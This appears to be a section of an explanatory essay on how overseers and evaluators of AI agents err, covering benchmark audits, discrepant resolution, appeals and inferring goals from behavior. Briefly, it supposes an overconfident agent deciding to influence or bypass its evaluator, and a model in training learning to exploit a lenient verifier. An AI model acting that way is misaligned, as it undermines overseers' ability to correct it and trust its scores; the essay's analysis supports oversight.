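An overseer's decision, like an agent's, can be sound and still turn out badly. Suppose a plan gains 1 if it works and loses 99 if it fails, while rejecting it is worth 0. Approving it is worthwhile only if it works more than 99% of the time. The agent says it is 99.5% sure the plan will work. If that confidence is accurate, approval is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 99, or 0.5, and the overseer should approve the plan. But if only 90% of the plans the agent is this sure about actually work, approval is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 99, or −9. An overseer with no record of how accurate the agent's confidence is can reasonably reject the plan, even if 90% of such plans would have worked.

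Now suppose the overseer can find out whether the plan will work, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If 90% of such plans work, checking first is worth 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, which is better than approving or rejecting the plan without checking. If a failure lost only 1 instead of 99, approving without a check would be worth 0.8, which is better than checking. Rejection is therefore easiest to defend when an error would be very harmful, when nobody can verify the agent's confidence, and when the agent could easily have asked first but didn't.

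Neither the stakes nor the difficulty of checking AlphaGo's estimates would have given an overseer much reason to veto move 37. A bad move could lose AlphaGo one game at most, and anyone could have tested its estimates against the results of many games. Asking AlphaGo to explain the move wouldn't have helped much, since it could offer little more than a probability of winning. If the stakes were higher, an overseer who couldn't understand an agent's explanation of its plan would have to rely on the agent's record or reject the plan.

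In the airline case, a single wrongly changed ticket does little harm, but an agent that serves thousands of customers would repeat the mistake every time. The model's remark that its plan "would be within policy" is no evidence of what the airline wants. Asking would take little effort, because one answer would cover every later customer with the same request. So it is reasonable to expect the agent to leave the ticket alone until the airline answers. If the airline then says it doesn't mind, marking the upgrade as a failure would be a false rejection.

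## Finding out whether the evaluator or the agent is mistaken

The airline could settle the dispute over the changed ticket by explaining the purpose of its rule. In most of the other cases, asking was not enough, and anyone who suspected the evaluator was mistaken had to find evidence. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | What the evaluator had wrong | How it came to light | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
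|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot hand | What chance looks like in 100 shots | Two economists redid the arithmetic | A corrected baseline | Very little, since the old data were enough |
| Marshmallow test | Whether the child had reason to trust the adult | Experimenters had some adults break promises | Taking trust into account | An extra session with each child |
| Coding benchmarks | Which solutions are allowed | Engineers reviewed tasks that models had failed | Looser or newly written tests | At least six engineers per audited task, or 40 hours to write a new one |
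| Expert answer keys | The facts in the key | Strong models disagreed with the key | Experts corrected it | Up to about a day of expert work on a hard problem |
| Scoring "I don't know" | How much harm a wrong answer does | Researchers compared error rates as well as accuracy | Deducting points for errors | A more reliable key, and a threshold that won't suit every user |
| Verifiers in training | Which forms of a correct answer are allowed | Language models rechecked rejected answers | A small model that rechecks rejections | 6% to 26% more training time, and a risk that the trained model learns to fool it |
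| Raters who see only a log | What the agent did | Mathematical analysis and simulated raters | Modeling the rater's beliefs | Knowledge of those beliefs, and it still failed in one of four tasks |
| Robot plans | What the robot's actions require | Researchers compared the robot's model with the person's | A short explanation | Up to almost two hours of computing, and it misleads if the robot is wrong |
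| Airline ticket | Perhaps nothing, as the rule's purpose was unclear | A model found an unforeseen route | A more explicit policy | Someone has to decide what the rule is for |

The cases differ most in whether anyone could check who was right without relying on the evaluator. Engineers can run a patch and physicists can redo a derivation, so they can tell which side was wrong and how often. Nobody has measured whether children who eat the marshmallow early do better when adults break promises, and the evidence about raters who see only a log comes mostly from simulations. In the airline case, there was no fact to check until someone stated the rule's purpose. Even when a check is possible, people may not make it. Anyone could have simulated the Cornell experiment with coin flips in 1985, but the error lasted about thirty years.

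### The chance that a rejected answer was right

Before investigating a rejection, one can estimate whether the evaluator or the agent is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an evaluator rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 95% of the time, it gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones in 1,000. The evaluator rejects 95 of the correct answers and 45 of the wrong ones, so 95 of the 140 rejected answers, or 68%, are correct.

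If the agent is right only 60% of the time, the same evaluator rejects 60 of its 600 correct answers and 360 of its 400 wrong ones. Now only 60 of 420 rejected answers, or 14%, were right. In general, the probability that a rejected answer was right is

a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)),

where a is the agent's accuracy, r is the share of correct answers the evaluator rejects, and w is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With r and w both at 10%, the result passes one half when the agent's accuracy passes 90%, which is the accuracy of the evaluator.

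An agent's true accuracy, a, is hard to find because the evaluator's errors distort its scores. Agents with true accuracies of 95% and 60% would score 86% and 58%. If we know r, the share of correct answers the evaluator rejects, and w, the share of wrong answers it accepts, we can calculate the true accuracy as (score − w) / (1 − r − w). But somebody has to check a sample of answers by other means to learn r and w. The formula also treats the evaluator's errors as random. When a rejection fits a known pattern, such as an angle in degrees where the key has radians, the error rate for that pattern is a better guide than the average.

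### Testing a disagreement

If the courier avoids the bridge because it is usually closed, a notice that it will stay open all week should change the courier's route. A courier who reads the notice and still takes the detour has some other reason. Researchers used the same method in the marshmallow experiments when they varied whether the adult kept promises.

The dispatcher could also send a few vans across the bridge and time them. The bridge is open 30% of the time, so crossings average 45 minutes, and the average of ten crossings would typically fall within about 7 minutes of that. Ten crossings would therefore be enough to show that the 20-minute detour is faster. If the bridge were open 75% of the time, crossings would average 22.5 minutes, and the dispatcher would need about 300 of them to show this reliably. Measuring outcomes thus takes longer to reveal small mistakes than large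 ones, though small mistakes also do less harm on each trip. The method is a poor choice when a single failure would be disastrous.

It may take less work to ask the agent which assumption its plan depends on. The courier could say that the bridge is closed on most days, and the dispatcher could check the bridge's records. The dispatcher needs to know only whether the bridge is open more than 80% of the time, because the better route changes at that point. This tests whether the plan is justified, but the agent may have chosen it for a different reason.

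Regrading helps if the new graders don't know the earlier verdict. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. But a filter for faults had selected all of these tasks, and "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of them. Including some tasks known to be sound would have shown how often the engineers wrongly found faults. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) includes such a control, a set of 47 human fixes, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

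New graders can also have different information. If graders who see an agent's full record approve of a silent installation and graders who see only the empty log mark it down, missing information probably explains the low score.

Rejections that share a format or method are another warning sign. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could extract answers from only 44% of a model's replies to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong by default. One can test whether format is the problem by rewriting some rejected answers in another format and resubmitting them. Rejections that cluster by method are harder to interpret, because the method may simply be bad.

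Patterns across many models can also expose a bad question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty z, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)), so stronger models should do better on every question. If they do worse on one, its answer key may be wrong. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions flagged this way.

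The method misses some faults, and it can flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. It also can't help when every model fails a question, because a wrong answer key and a very hard question produce the same results.

### The trap of auditing only failures

Checking answers takes time, so auditors often start with the ones marked wrong. This finds false rejections but misses false acceptances, so each correction raises the score. For example, suppose an agent answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly but scores 58% because the evaluator rejects 60 correct answers and accepts 40 wrong ones. A perfect reviewer who rechecks only the failures would restore the 60 correct answers and raise the score to 64%, which is further from the true 60% than the original score was.

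Medical researchers know this problem as *discrepant resolution*. They compare a new test with an older, fallible one, and use a third test only where the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 people. The two tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test then shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. If researchers correct the older test's results in those eight cases, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But the two tests were both wrong about seven other people, whom nobody rechecked because the tests agreed, so the new test was right about 212 people, or 96.4%.

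Agreement can't fall under this procedure, whatever the third test finds. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. In this example, flipping a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise agreement to about 98% on average. The FDA advises using a definitive test to recheck at least some of the cases where the tests agree. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that a third test favored the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers left the original results unchanged because they had retested only disagreements and the third test was itself fallible.

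Auditing only successes has the opposite effect, making scores look too high. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and assumed that maintainers would reject all the others. After METR adjusted for the human baseline, the maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Correcting for the few false rejections METR found changed little. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark started from tasks that a model had often failed, and it made the scores look too low. Both findings can be true because the two audits looked for different errors.

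Excellent results can conceal false acceptances, and they leave an audit of failures almost nothing to examine. *Auditing the Audit* also describes a model that scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test for social stereotypes, and so seemed almost perfectly fair. But the scoring program had counted the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as the right answer, so the model had preferred the stereotype nearly every time.

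Auditors can avoid the trap by randomly sampling both accepted and rejected answers. In the example with the 60% agent, a sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about 7 wrong ones, and a sample of 100 rejected answers about 14 right ones. Applying those rates to the 580 accepted and 420 rejected answers brings the estimate back to about 60%.

A small sample of both flagged and unflagged cases can also show which kind to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses this approach to audit labels that language models assign to records. In one pilot audit of 350 records, the model had missed 62 that it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 8. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, so the next round would concentrate on unflagged records. The pilot has to be large enough, though, because in a simulation with random errors, 400 records were too few to tell which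 kind mattered more, while a sample of 1,500 correctly showed that the flagged ones did.

Automated auditors need the same caution. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tests one called BenchGuard on 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators had confirmed. An audit had found those defects, so the test can't show how many others remain undiscovered.

### What behavior can't show

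An evaluator may also need to know what the agent was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be inferred from behavior alone. They describe an agent as a goal together with a *planner* that turns the goal into actions. The courier's detours fit a courier who wants to be fast and plans well, but they also fit one who wants to be slow and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. Both would switch to the bridge on learning that it was open, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by changing the environment. The detours even fit a courier who has no goal and follows a fixed list of responses.

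Preferring the simplest explanation probably doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, and "this agent wants to do exactly what it does" adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior. They conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, because it also has to say which actions were mistakes and how large they were. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Simplicity can't rule out the courier who wants to be slow either, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds little length.

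People still judge each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. If we assume that people usually choose well when a decision is easy and they know the facts, we can rule out the explanation that the courier wants to be slow.

Looking inside the agent can help too. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better because he seems confident. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she is playing for money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's behavior and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants him to win. But this works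 only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent.

These limits matter when an evaluator tries to explain a strange choice by inferring a different goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this systematically, by working backward from behavior to the rewards an agent seems to be pursuing. This requires assumptions about how the agent makes choices and what its actions lead to. The limits don't affect a dispute about whether a program runs or a formula is correct, because the task sets the goal.

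*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a wrong assumption can do. It measures the distance between two goals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all possible strategies in the same order. If the observer is even slightly wrong about what actions lead to, or about how much the agent discounts later rewards, the standard methods can't guarantee an inferred goal within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which the two goals are almost unrelated.

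Even a tiny error about the odds can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a person can take a sure gain of 1 point or toss a fair coin, winning 1,000 points on heads and losing 1,000 on tails. The toss is worth 0 on average, so the person takes the sure point. An observer correctly works out that the person values the toss at 0, but thinks heads comes up only 49.9% of the time. The observer could then conclude that winning is worth about 1,004 points to the person, while losing still subtracts 1,000. A robot that adopted this inferred goal and knew the coin was fair would value the toss at about 2 points and choose it, although the person would prefer the sure point.

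If the observer had known that the gain and the loss were equally large, it could have ruled out this explanation. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible goals may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true goal remains among them. Their theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that small errors usually have large effects. Misestimating how often a person makes random mistakes does no harm here, much as in Milli and colleagues' model of the obedient robot.

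*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer study by Skalse and Abate, separates these errors from ambiguity, where several goals explain the same behavior equally well. Observing an agent in several environments can reduce ambiguity, but it doesn't correct a false assumption about how the agent chooses. To correct that assumption, researchers can build in known human habits, such as impatience and dislike of risk, or learn a model of human choice from data. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of the agent reduced the errors in the inferred goals. Other work they cite shows that a wrong assumption about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. For example, a dispatcher who doesn't know that a bridge has a weight limit might conclude that the driver of a heavy van dislikes bridges.

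### How remedies affect both kinds of error

Correcting a wrong answer key can reduce both errors, since an evaluator using that key rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches it. The correction can also change rankings a great deal. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models compared on GSM8K, then second after the benchmark was revised.

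Repairing a faulty question can introduce new faults. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models rewrote faulty questions from TruthfulQA. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the checking program found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. The checker also makes mistakes, so these figures are rough, but they are still a good reason to recheck a question after repairing it.

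Accepting more solutions reduces false rejections but may let more wrong answers through, and a model in training can learn to exploit a lenient verifier. Modeling the evaluator's beliefs can reduce both kinds of error, because it corrects for work the evaluator undervalues and work that only looks good. But a wrong model of those beliefs can add errors of either kind.

The effect of appeals and second evaluators depends on which answers they cover. The table uses 1,000 answers from the agent that is right 60% of the time. Each evaluator rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, and its errors are independent of the other evaluators' errors.

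| Procedure | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 60 | 40 |
| A second evaluator can overturn any rejection | 6 | 76 |
| A second evaluator can overturn any acceptance | 114 | 4 |
| The agent appeals 90% of its correct rejected answers and 20% of its wrong ones | 11 | 47 |
| Three evaluators vote on every answer | 17 | 11 |

Automatic review of every rejection nearly doubles the number of wrong answers accepted, because the second evaluator rechecks 360 wrong answers and accepts a tenth of them. Appeals avoid most of this increase if the agent can tell which of its rejected answers are correct. The vote reduces both kinds of error but requires three times as many evaluations.

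All these improvements depend on the evaluators making different mistakes. If all three use the same faulty answer key, they will reject the same correct answers, and a unanimous vote will be no better than a single verdict. A second evaluator is most useful if it relies on different evidence, for example if one runs the code and the other reads it.

### When the agent wrongly blames the evaluator

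An agent that overestimates itself will also overestimate how often its evaluator is wrong. Suppose the agent that is right 60% of the time believes it is right 95% of the time. It will expect 68% of its rejected answers to be correct, when the true figure is 14%.

The number of rejections should make the agent suspicious. If the agent were 95% accurate, the evaluator should reject about 14% of its answers, but it rejects 42%. To keep believing that it is 95% accurate, the agent would have to assume that the evaluator rejects about 39% of correct answers instead of 10%. Someone could test that by giving the evaluator 30 answers known to be correct. It should reject about 3 of them if the agent is wrong and about 12 if the agent is right. The sample should resemble the disputed answers in format and subject, or it may not include the kind of correct answer that the evaluator rejects.

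The danger is greater if the agent can do more than complain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change how a person behaves. If the agent believes the person chooses badly by the person's own standards, it will calculate that taking over the person's choices would serve them better. An agent that reasoned this way about its evaluator could decide to influence or bypass the evaluator, and it could be wrong about both the evaluator's goals and its own accuracy. Someone else should therefore check any complaint the agent makes, and the original decision should stand until they have done so.

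A small penalty for failed appeals can discourage baseless ones. If a successful appeal earns 1 point and a failed one loses 3, appealing is worthwhile only when the agent is more than 75% sure of winning. An overconfident agent will still appeal too often at first, but reviewers can track its results. If it says it is 90% sure each time and wins only 10 of its first 50 appeals, they have good reason to give its next claim of 90% much less weight.
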